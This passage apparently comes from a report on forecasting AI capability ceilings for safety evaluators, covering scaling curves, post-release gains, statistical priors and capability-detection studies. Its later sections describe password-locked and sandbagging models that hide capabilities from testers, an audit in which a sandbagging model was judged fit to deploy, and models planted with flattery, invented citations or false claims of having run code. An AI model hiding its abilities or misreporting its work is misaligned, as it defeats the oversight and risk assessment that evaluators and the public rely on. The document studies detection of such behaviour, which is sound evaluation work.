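Here z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the lowest score, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and β set the curve's position and steepness. An ordinary fit would follow the average score. This one follows the 98th percentile by penalising a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it.

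For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems, and 42% on GPQA (difficult science questions). An evaluator could use these figures as the upper part of a prior for a new model with that much training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves on later models by dividing the leaderboard into four periods, fitting a curve to each of the first three, and checking what share of models in the next period stayed below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is large relative to the 2% of models that are supposed to exceed the curve. If only 96% stayed below it, twice as many models as intended would exceed it.

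The main failure was in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also modelled how the boundary changes with a model's size and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the estimated boundary on the mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Compute alone would have predicted a small model's mathematical ability very poorly.

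The tests on later periods covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they don't show how well the curve extrapolates to a model larger than any before it, which is the hardest case for a frontier evaluator. Many of the scores also come from different versions of the same base model, so thousands of results give much less evidence about a new model than thousands of independent results would.

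A model's capabilities can also exceed the 98th-percentile boundary. If an attacker tried 100 post-training methods, each with an independent 2% chance of exceeding the boundary, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if their data underrepresent a better family of models or methods.

Their comparison of models before and after post-training gives direct evidence of headroom. Models that had received only their initial training were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. So if an evaluator's stated limit includes fine-tuning, the prior should allow for much larger gains on mathematics than on knowledge.

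### Headroom needs its own term

The main objection to trend-based priors is that a trend fitted to demonstrated scores predicts demonstrated scores, not capabilities that testing has missed. For April, AISI forecast what a model would do with 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold. AISI keeps this setup so that it can compare results from different years.

To forecast capability within a wider limit, evaluators have to add headroom:

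log₂ c = log₂ h + log₂ m.

Here c is the horizon that better elicitation within the limit would show, h is the horizon under the standard test, and m is the ratio of c to h. The trend gives a prior for h, but the prior for m has to come from other evidence, such as tests at larger token budgets or gains found after earlier models were released. AISI found that trends are steeper at larger budgets, so m may be rising.

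The second term can add more uncertainty than the first. In the example above, the trend without a break has a standard deviation of 0.45 doublings, so its 95% range extends a factor of 1.8 in each direction. If log₂ m has an independent standard deviation of 0.6, the combined standard deviation is 0.75 and the range extends a factor of 2.8 in each direction. The centre of the forecast also rises by the average headroom.

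### When a model scores below trend

Epoch's trend line passes through models that set a record on release, so most other models fall below it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155.9 in April 2026, which was 3.9 points below the line and outside the 90% range. That gap was ordinary for an Opus model, since Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 were 4.3 and 3.8 points below the line at release. Evaluators should check that a trend describes comparable models before treating a low score as a surprise.

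If a model's score is low even by the standard of comparable models, the model may be weaker than expected, or the testers may have elicited less of what it can do. In an invented example, the trend predicts a horizon of 2 hours under the standard test, and comparable models typically reach four times their standard horizon with better elicitation. Evaluators expect the new model to reach 8 hours with better elicitation, but it reaches only 1 hour in the standard test. If they assume that better elicitation always multiplies the horizon by four, they will lower their estimate from 8 hours to 4.

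Headroom varies between models, however, and a model with unusually large headroom will score low in the standard test. Suppose capability under good elicitation varies around its trend with a standard deviation of σ_c doublings, and headroom varies independently with a standard deviation of σ_m. If both follow normal distributions, the share of the shortfall that evaluators should attribute to weakness is

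σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_m²),

and the rest is extra headroom. The table applies this to the shortfall of one doubling.

| σ_c | σ_m | Share due to weakness | Expected horizon with better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 4.0 hours |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 5.7 hours |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 7.0 hours |

In the last row, a score at half the predicted level hardly lowers the estimate of what the model can do. If evaluators stopped testing because the model looked weak, they would stop when its expected headroom was a factor of seven.

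More elicitation can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose that an extra week of work typically adds 0.5 doublings for a weak model and 1.2 for an under-elicited one, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. A gain of 1.1 doublings would then be about three times as likely if the model had been under-elicited, so observing it would raise the probability of under-elicitation from 50% to 75%. Evaluators should give comparable earlier models the same extra work, because a new scaffold might help every model.

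A later version of the model is weaker evidence of headroom. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and the August version scored 155.2. If DeepSeek trained the model further between the two versions, the gain counts as headroom in the April model only if the stated limit included that training.

A model could also score low deliberately. In its December 2025 report, AISI found that models could sometimes underperform when testers told them to, but found no evidence that they tried to do so on their own. If evaluators suspect that a model is underperforming deliberately, they should put less weight on a small gain from extra prompting, because the model could hold back in those tests too.

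## Improvements found after a model's release

People keep finding better ways to use an AI model after its developer releases it. Evaluators can use the known gains from such improvements in earlier models as evidence for the headroom term, which a trend in demonstrated scores leaves out. The record of these gains is uneven, though, because it consists mostly of successes and people tend to stop working on a model soon after a better one comes out.

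### Five kinds of enhancement

In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. They sorted them into five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser that the model learns to use
- prompting, such as showing the model solved examples or asking it to think step by step
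- scaffolding, which may also pass information between several copies of the model
- solution choice, which means generating many answers and picking one
- data, which means producing more or better examples for fine-tuning

It is hard to compare a gain of ten points on a mathematics benchmark with ten points on a quiz about facts, so Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

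C′ / C.

One survey measured enhancements made after training by how much more training compute would have improved the model equally. Most were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute on at least one benchmark, and some to more than 20 times. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, although some enhancements made the model far more expensive to run.

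| Enhancement | Largest gain | Smaller gains | Fine-tuning, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which uses five tools | More than 20, on facts, mathematics and dates | None on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26, on a language benchmark | About 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| A second model that rates 100 answers | More than 26, on mathematics | Tested on one benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
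| Minerva, fine-tuned on cleaned scientific papers | More than 67, on mathematics | About 5 on easier science and mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took results from other papers and usually looked for a small enhanced model that had beaten a larger plain one. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Where the data allowed no such comparison, they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. In one case, better feedback for a model that rates answers raised the score by 8 points. Separately, 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20 points, so the estimated gain was

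200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Davidson and colleagues say that some of the estimates from this method seem implausibly high, and they have little confidence in any single one. For example, they estimated that adding a vote among many answers gave Minerva a gain of 1.2 million on a set of hard mathematics problems. If extra training hardly improves scores on a benchmark, even a modest improvement will look equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Some of the larger models used for comparison also had too little training for their size, which makes the enhancement look better. When they repeated the estimate for step-by-step prompting with newer models, the gains were smaller.

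### Why the gains don't multiply

Two enhancements with gains of 10 each can have a combined gain of less than 100 if they fix some of the same mistakes. In an invented example, giving a model a calculator lets it solve 20 more problems out of 100, and choosing among many answers also lets it solve 20 more, but 15 of those are the same problems. Together, the two enhancements add 25 points. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, each enhancement alone has a gain of 10, and the pair has a gain of 10^(25/20), or about 18.

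Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish in this way, but they found few studies that reported enhancements both separately and together. One of these studies covered AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its developers made six changes, one after another, to a model with a billion parameters, and its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Three of the changes lowered the score slightly, and two others accounted for all of the net gain.

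The gain also depends on model size. Step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, so an estimate from a small model may be too low for a larger successor. But developers have since built some of the older enhancements into their models. A model trained to reason at length already thinks step by step, so an evaluator who adds the 2023 gain for step-by-step prompting to its score would count the same improvement twice.

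Compute-equivalent gains fit easily into a forecast based on training compute. A gain of 5 adds 0.7 to the base-10 logarithm of compute, and a gain of 20 adds 1.3, so an evaluator can read the expected score that much further along the fitted curve. But the curve and the gain must refer to the same kind of task, since Minerva gained far more on hard mathematics than on easier problems.

### Gains on recent models

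ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In December 2025, an independent researcher submitted a system that combined three commercial models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system generates up to 29 answers to each puzzle, some from text, some from pictures and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and choose two to submit.

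The system scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had never seen, 20 points higher than the 52.9% GPT-5.2 had scored alone. The cost per puzzle rose about twentyfold, from $1.90 to $38.99, bringing the total for all 120 puzzles to roughly $4,700.

Land had spent several months developing the method on earlier models. He finished it in December, after GPT-5.2 became available, and submitted it on the 15th, so adapting it took at most about two weeks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, did not announce the result until 3 February 2026, so the time between the model's release and the announcement is a poor measure of how hard the improvement was to find. Evaluators who keep the best scaffolds from the previous generation could find a gain like this before release.

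It is less clear how much of the gain came from GPT-5.2. It supplied 21 of the 29 answers and all three judges, while Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the other eight answers. The full 20 points count as headroom if an evaluator's stated limit allows attackers to combine models; otherwise, only part of the gain counts. On the public puzzles, the judging step added about 4 points over taking the most common answer.

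Even Land's system did not perform at its best in the official test. A privacy setting prevented the models from running code as they worked, and many requests to OpenAI's servers failed and had to be resent, which raised the cost. On the public puzzles, where the models could run code, the system scored 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle. However, Land had tuned the system on those puzzles, so some of the difference from its official score may be due to overfitting.

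The same leaderboard shows another gain by outsiders. Poetiq, a company that builds systems on top of other developers' models, reached 54.0% with Gemini 3 Pro at $30.57 per puzzle. Google's own high-compute version, Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle. So a developer's score at its most expensive setting isn't a safe upper bound on what others can achieve with its models.

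Google DeepMind made a larger improvement in mathematics. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold in which one agent plans a project and assigns parts of it to others, which search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review one another's work. The scaffold uses standard Gemini models without special training. In May 2026, they reported that it had solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, in a blind test by Epoch AI. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

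The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 48 problems. Treating the two results as independent gives a rough 95% range of 11 to 47 points. Some of the gain may come from Deep Think, which the scaffold can call on for difficult steps. To use the result in a prior, evaluators would also need the base model's release date and the cost per problem. The cost matters because a $10 limit per problem might exclude a gain that a $1,000 limit would include.

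Further improvements may be possible with the same base model. Zheng and colleagues left out several of Google's specialised systems for proofs and search, and write that one of them, Aletheia, would add considerable power but use more compute. The 48% is therefore a lower bound under any limit that allows such systems.

### Turning the record into a prior

Before evaluators collect examples, they need a reference class, the group of cases they will treat as comparable to the new model. They have to decide which models belong to it, which test counts as the baseline, which methods and costs the limit allows, and how large an improvement must be to count. Each choice can change the answer. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its second-highest reasoning setting and 52.9% at its highest, which cost 51 cents more per puzzle. Land's gain would be almost 30 points if measured from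 the lower setting.

The limit can also rule out an enhancement with impressive published results. METR (2024) found this when it tested scaffolds on several versions of GPT-4. Some published agents, including one that Davidson and colleagues credit with a gain of more than 10 on a coding benchmark, assume that a model can submit several answers and get feedback on each. METR's tasks didn't allow that. Another scaffold performed very poorly until METR changed how the scaffold handled long outputs and commands that ran too long.

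After defining the class, evaluators should list every model in it before looking for gains. Otherwise they will start from published successes and miss the models with no reported gains. They should also note how long people worked on each model, because a lack of reported gains is weaker evidence of no headroom if people replaced the model after three months than if they worked on it for a year.

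Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, handles both problems. Suppose that people find a first large gain at a constant rate λ per month. If d models had such a gain, and T is the total number of months people spent on all the models before either a gain or a replacement, the likelihood is proportional to

λ^d · e^(−λT).

Given d gains in T total months of observation, the best estimate of the monthly rate λ is d/T, and the chance of at least one gain within m months is 1 − e^(−λm). If the prior on λ is Gamma(α, β), the posterior is Gamma(α + d, β + T), so evaluators can start from a prior based on another developer's models and update it.

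Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class contains eight earlier models. A gain counts if it at least doubles the odds of success (successes divided by failures) within the stated limit. People found such a gain in the first model after 1 month, in the second after 3 and in the third after 5. They found none in the other five, which they worked on for 3, 3, 4, 6 and 11 months before moving to newer models. In total, they found three gains in 36 months of work, or one every 12 months.

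| How the evaluators use the record | Chance of a gain within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the models with published gains | 100% | 100% |
| Count all eight, ignoring how long people worked on them | 38% | 38% |
| Count all eight, allowing for time | 63% | 86% |
| The same, but assume half of all models have no such gain to find | 45% | 50% |

The last two rows fit the invented record almost equally well, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A few short observations can't show whether every model has a large gain that takes a while to find, or half of them have one that people find quickly. This is the same problem as separating a and b in Goel and Okumoto's formula. Even if every model has a gain to find, three events are too few to give a precise rate, and the 95% range for the chance of finding it within 12 months is about 19% to 95%.

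Calendar months are also a poor measure of effort, because thousands of people may work on a popular model and only a few on an obscure one. Where possible, T should be the number of serious attempts, or the money spent on them. The method also assumes that developers' reasons for replacing a model are unrelated to its headroom. If they quickly replace models that turn out to be hard to improve, those models will have shorter records, and the estimated rate will be too high.

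The prior needs to cover the size of a later improvement as well as its probability. A change in odds is easier to apply to a new benchmark than a change in percentage points, because it can't push a score above 100%. Land's system multiplied GPT-5.2's odds of solving a puzzle by 2.4, and the AI co-mathematician multiplied Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds by about 4. Gains like these would raise a new model's score from 40% to 62% or 73%. This report includes both examples because their gains were large, so they would make a poor estimate of a typical gain.

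### Opposing biases in the record

People are more likely to publish an improvement than a failed attempt. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers may also choose the benchmarks on which their methods look best, and are more likely to compare an enhancement with extra training compute when the comparison makes the enhancement look good. Choosing benchmarks this way can greatly inflate the reported gain. If a method's true gains on five benchmarks average 5 points with a standard deviation of 5, the largest of the five will average about 11 points.

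Listing every model in advance corrects for missing failures but doesn't correct the size of the published gains. To correct the size, evaluators can repeat the published methods on unseen tasks or shrink the gains by judgement. If they halve the two gains above on a logarithmic scale, the new model's 40% rises to 51% or 57% instead.

Negative results also help evaluators see where extra effort is unlikely to improve performance, but few authors publish them. Land reports that the models did worse when told to follow a fixed reasoning template or when they repeatedly refined the same answer, because both methods made the answers less varied. He also shows one puzzle on which all 29 attempts failed.

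Replacing a model quickly has the opposite effect. Land writes that single models released after his submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. Few people then have a reason to find out what else GPT-5.2 could do, so the record of its gains ends and its last score looks like its limit.

Evaluators have no reason to expect the two biases to cancel, because selective publication mainly exaggerates the size of gains, while early replacement mainly hides how often gains exist and how far they go. An evaluator who discounts published gains but ignores early replacement will probably underestimate headroom, especially over a long period.

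Evaluators could check directly by retesting several models from a year ago that have since been replaced. They would choose the models regardless of whether anyone had reported a gain, give each the same budget and the best current scaffolds, and publish every result. This would reveal some of the gains that people missed because the models were replaced early. It needn't cost much, since Land's official run cost less than $5,000. It would still miss any gains that people might find with several more years of work.

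### Whether anyone can set an upper bound

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in March 2023 that neither OpenAI nor its partners had "a clue as to the true extent of GPT-4's capability surface" (quoted in Willison, 2023). A stronger claim is that nobody can yet put a reliable upper bound on what any current model could do with good elicitation. For example, no existing test could refute the claim that today's best models could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team had four years and a tenth of the compute used for the model's initial training, though many people would doubt it.

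The last models that researchers studied thoroughly may have been BERT, a language model from 2018, and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. Thousands of people worked on them for years. Later models have probably been studied less thoroughly, largely for practical reasons. Developers replace their models within months, so nobody spends four years on one. The tasks that people care about also change every couple of years, such as from conversation to long coding projects. And good elicitation could include direct changes to a model's internal activity, and methods that nobody has invented yet.

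The survey by Davidson and colleagues offers some support for this view. Of the enhancements it covers, only Minerva's fine-tuning used around 10% of the original training compute, and it produced one of the largest gains, though only on hard mathematics. Fine-tuning on that scale might therefore reveal much more in a narrow field than the usual elicitation does. But Minerva's base model had little specialised training in mathematics, so a current model might gain less.

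One reply is that developers have since done much of this work themselves. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, draws out many easily reached abilities, at least on tasks similar to the training tasks and at similar running costs. More may remain to be drawn out on messier tasks that are hard to score automatically. An evaluator could set a rough upper bound on a model's ability at these tasks by assuming that good elicitation would make it as capable at them as it already is at the tasks it was trained for. This assumption is probably cautious for most office work, but it would fail if the model had an unusual ability outside the areas its developer trained.

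The recent gains only partly fit this reply. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reason at length, and a computer can often check answers to puzzles and mathematics problems, so developers should already have found much of the easy improvement in these areas. Scaffolds still multiplied the odds of success by 2.4 in one case and about 4 in the other. But Land's gain required roughly twenty times the spending, which is consistent with the view that most of the cheap improvements have already been found. AISI also found large gains on cyber tasks when it tested with larger token budgets.

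Another reply is that evaluators can learn a lot without a strict upper bound. They can look at trends, spend serious effort on a few models, and see how quickly the returns diminish. A forecast based on that evidence can make some claims much less likely, though it won't prove that a capability is absent. This resolves much of the practical worry, because a prior only needs to assign probabilities. But the evidence doesn't help with methods that differ greatly from those in the record.

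The AI safety researcher David Krueger finds it somewhat compelling that current elicitation methods would fail on a sufficiently advanced system, and he thinks they may start to fail gradually. Evaluators might then mistake a widening gap between measured and actual capabilities for an ordinary series of weak results. He also doubts that every such failure would show the recognisable signs of a model hiding its abilities.

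Fine-tuning might not close such a gap. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes several ways it could fail. A model might do best with strategies very different from the human demonstrations used to train it, or it might need more examples than evaluators have. Redwood calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

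The two sides often have different limits on time, resources and access in mind. Evaluators can use the record of past improvements to give a reasonable range for headroom when an attacker has two weeks, $50 per task and no access to the model's weights. There are almost no comparable cases for a team with the weights, four years and a tenth of the original training compute, so nobody knows enough to justify a narrow prior there.

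Time since release matters partly because someone may invent a new kind of method, as happened with reasoning models. If a method this important arrives once every three years on average (a hypothetical rate), the chance that one arrives is 15% within six months and 74% within four years. A developer can give this possibility a small weight in its prior if it plans to withdraw the model after six months, but not if it publishes the weights, because people can keep using them indefinitely.

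## Planting known capabilities to measure how many get found

Several earlier examples depended on the detection rate, which evaluators mostly had to guess. Testers can't calculate it from a search alone, because they don't know what they missed. They can measure it by having one team plant bugs in a program, or train a model to hide a capability, and having another team search without knowing what is there.

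### Fault seeding in software

Software testers call this fault seeding. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) describes a method due to Mills, in which known errors are added to a program at random and testers then look for planted and natural errors together. Suppose testers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 4 natural ones. If they found the same share of natural errors as planted ones, 80%, the program had 4/0.8 = 5 natural errors, and one has not been found.

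The estimate depends on the assumption that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. Even if that is true, the numbers are small. Duran and Wiorkowski showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for this kind of test. If the natural total is N and all N + 10 bugs were equally likely to be among the 12 that testers found, the probability that exactly 8 of the 12 are planted is

C(10, 8) × C(N, 4) / C(N + 10, 12).

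This is 49% if N is 4 or 5, 37% if N is 6, and 7.5% if N is 10. With flat priors on the detection rate and on N, the 95% range for the natural total is 4 to 11. Bugs also differ in how easy they are to find, and *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommends a model that allows for this.

### Planted bugs that were too easy

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption by running eight fuzzers, which are programs that feed altered inputs to other software and watch for crashes, for a total of more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the test programs together contained 204 planted bugs and 50 publicly reported natural ones. The fuzzers found 155 of the planted bugs (76%) and none of the natural ones.

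If natural bugs had been as easy to find as planted ones, the chance of missing all 50 would have been about 1 in 10³¹. The result is hard to reconcile with a detection rate for natural bugs much above 6%. Mills's method would have estimated that there were zero natural bugs (0/0.76).

The planted bugs were easy to find partly because the software that inserts them follows the path a program takes on an ordinary input, so they tend to sit close to code that fuzzers reach anyway. Many are also triggered by a single fixed number in the input. The fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without help and 655 when it had a list of the constants in each program. Newer planted bugs depend on three numbers at once, but some fuzzers got around this by setting two of them to 0 or 1.

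Some of the gap may have other causes. Bundt and colleagues left out the extra checks that make hidden memory errors crash a program, because planted bugs crash without them. Without those checks, the fuzzers could have triggered a natural bug without anyone noticing. The natural bugs had also survived whatever testing the programs went through before release. But evaluators of AI models have the same problem, since the capabilities they worry about are the ones that routine testing missed.

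### Capabilities behind a password

In AI, the planted capability is usually hidden in a "password-locked" model, which does well on a task when the prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. Its makers can use the password to confirm that the capability is present, and testers try to recover it without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. It used models with about 7 billion parameters from DeepSeek and Mistral on four main tasks: 3,837 coding problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code to criticise, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

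The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, performance often stayed far below the level the password unlocked, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and code criticism, but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model's early attempts were too poor to learn from.

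*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used prompting, activation steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning to try to recover hidden capabilities from password-locked models and from a new kind of model built to resist elicitation better. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of model and steering failed on both. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant kind. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access to do it.

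An evaluator who can only send prompts therefore needs a different prior from one who can fine-tune, and the size of the difference depends on the task. Both studies measure how much performance testers recover when they already know which task to test. In a real campaign, testers also have to choose which tasks to test, and they can run out of time.

### A blind test with a deadline

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closer to those conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid some of their capability during testing. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the first team had trained them.

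In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They caught one of the two models with hidden capabilities, but they also wrongly flagged all three harmless models and described the other model with hidden capabilities as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They caught the model they had missed but became less confident that the one they had caught earlier had hidden capabilities, and they ended with two of five correct.

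Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration could recover the hidden performance of both models, but the campaign detected only one of them. The searchers had no time to set up fine-tuning on the task that would have exposed the second model. Taylor and colleagues found out only afterwards that it would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points. Evaluators need a prior on the share of hidden capabilities a campaign detects, which depends on deadlines and poor choices as well as the power of the method.

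A recovery count means little without a count of false alarms on harmless models, because a team that flagged every model would find every planted case. Fine-tuning on one example also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points. The 35-point gain was much larger than the 13 points the password unlocked, so some of it was probably new learning or headroom that nobody had planted.

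Taylor and colleagues made ten models, including five for a practice round, and say that this is too few to estimate detection rates.

### Larger studies from 2026

The 2026 studies have more cases, but they plant behaviours (things a model tends to do) instead of capabilities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second model write many varied prompts.

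Success varied widely around these averages. With chat access alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. A measured detection rate also depends partly on how researchers made the test cases. Averaged across tools, success was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar effect in one case, where retraining a planted model raised the accuracy of an interpretability tool from 0.56 to 0.76.

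In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried a more sensitive method. They fine-tuned a small share of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour and measured how readily the model learned it. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. The method distinguished all seven of the AuditBench models they tested from an ordinary model. In a separate set of five models, ten kinds of prompting attack had failed to distinguish any model from its harmless counterpart.

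Kane and colleagues detected seven out of seven, but only after filtering the AuditBench models by how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour. Filtering was reasonable, since nobody can find a behaviour that training failed to plant. However, it also removed cases in which the behaviour was present but faint, and those may be the closest to what evaluators face. Their detection method also needs examples of the behaviour, so someone has to suspect it first.

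### From recovery counts to a prior

Let q be the chance that a given campaign finds a capability that is present. If evaluators start from a flat prior and their campaign finds x of n planted cases, the posterior is

Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1).

If testing finds 8 of 10 planted cases, the posterior for q is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 75% and a 95% range of 48% to 94%. If it finds 40 of 50, the posterior is Beta(41, 11), with a mean of 79% and a 95% range of 67% to 89%. In Goel and Okumoto's formula, q is 1 − e^(−bt), where b is the detection rate. The top of the 95% range for b is therefore about four times the bottom with ten planted cases, and two times the bottom with fifty.

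n has to be the number of separate cases, not the number of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues made 896 runs with chat access alone. If the runs were independent, the 95% range for the success rate would be 32% to 39%. That range describes how well the same agent would do on the same 56 models, but an evaluator wants to know about a behaviour that isn't in the set. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure, though it doesn't look extreme given the counts above), the prior for a new behaviour is about Beta(0.5, 1.0). In the terms used for drug trials, its effective sample size is one and a half cases.

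### How far the results transfer

Planted capabilities differ from natural ones in ways that mostly make them easier to find. Developers train a locked model to do the task well before they lock it, so it already has the whole skill. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this may make the hidden skill easier to elicit than a natural one. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards.

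A password-locked model also tests only one kind of headroom, because it is designed to release the capability when the prompt contains a short piece of text. The gains in earlier sections came from 50-million-token budgets or from scaffolds that took months to develop, and a password-locked model doesn't test whether evaluators would find gains of that kind. A planted capability also can't represent one that needs a method nobody has invented, because the people who plant it must be able to show that it is there.

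For demonstrations, Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-4's answers or an answer key, and Taylor and colleagues used a stronger model's answers. But evaluators testing whether a model exceeds every human expert at some task have nobody to write the demonstrations.

On the other hand, some planted cases are unusually hard to find because their makers were trying to fool the testers. Taylor and colleagues accept that their models may be harder to detect than ones that underperform by accident. Most natural capabilities aren't hidden on purpose, and ordinary prompting finds many of them on the first day. This is a good reason to think that planted cases can understate how much of a model's total capability testers find. The reasoning applies less to capabilities still unfound after the first week, because the easy methods have already missed them.

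There is a little direct evidence on natural cases. Kane and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Fine-tuning 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as fine-tuning all of them. For two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have, the figure was zero. So the method can work on a behaviour nobody planted. But other researchers had already found this one with a large search for prompts, so it could be found without the method.

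Evaluators can put these doubts into the prior with a mixture, as statisticians do for earlier drug trials:

p(q) = (1 − w) × Beta(9, 3) + w × Beta(1, 9).

The first part assumes that the campaign finds real capabilities at the same rate as planted ones. The second part, which has weight w, assumes that the planted cases are a poor guide and that the campaign finds only about 10% of the capabilities present. The 10% is a judgement, though it is higher than the share of natural bugs that the fuzzers found. Flattening Beta(9, 3) instead would leave the centre near 75%, which most of the reasons above suggest is too high.

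The table uses w = 30%, which is also an invented figure. The last column shows how many more dangerous capabilities are expected by the earlier evaluators, who began with a Gamma(6, 1) prior on the number of such capabilities and found two. For a given q, they expect 8(1 − q)/(1 + q) more, and the column averages this over their beliefs about q after seeing their result.

| Planted cases found | Doubt about transfer | Mean of q | 95% range for q | Expected number undiscovered |
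|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | None | 75% | 48% to 94% | 1.3 |
| 40 of 50 | None | 79% | 67% to 89% | 1.0 |
| 8 of 10 | 30% | 56% | 1% to 93% | 2.3 |
| 40 of 50 | 30% | 58% | 1% to 88% | 2.1 |

Planting forty more cases lowers the expected number of undiscovered capabilities by 0.2 or 0.3, while the doubt about transfer raises it by about 1. Under a rule that lets testers stop when they expect fewer than two more, they could stop in the first two rows but not in the others.

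After the first ten or so planted cases, evaluators would therefore learn more from different kinds of case than from more of the same kind. They could vary the task, how the case was made and how strongly it was hidden, then treat each kind as a group and partially pool the groups. The spread between groups gives a rough minimum for how far natural capabilities might differ from all the planted groups.

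Evaluators could also use capabilities that nobody planted, such as those that people found in some older models only months after release. They could give such a model to a team that doesn't know its history, allow only the methods and budget available at launch, and count how many of the later discoveries the team makes. There would be few cases, and it would be hard to find skilled testers who hadn't heard of the discoveries. The count would also leave out capabilities that nobody has found yet, so it would still overstate how much testing finds, but probably by less than a count of planted cases would.

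## Safety-critical software that passes every test

The protection system of a nuclear power station must shut down the reactor in an emergency. Engineers can put its software through thousands of simulated emergencies without seeing it fail, and an assessor then has to judge from that record how reliable the software is. AI evaluators are in a similar position when a model attempts a dangerous task hundreds of times and never succeeds. In both cases the testers have seen no bad events and need to know how common such events could still be. But the bad event is a failure for the software and a success for the AI model, so advice about cautious assumptions for software can't be applied to AI models unchanged.

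### What zero events can show

If each test independently has a chance p of producing the event, the chance of seeing none in n tests is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. For large n, that means any p above about 3/n, so 300 tests without the event rule out rates above about 1%.

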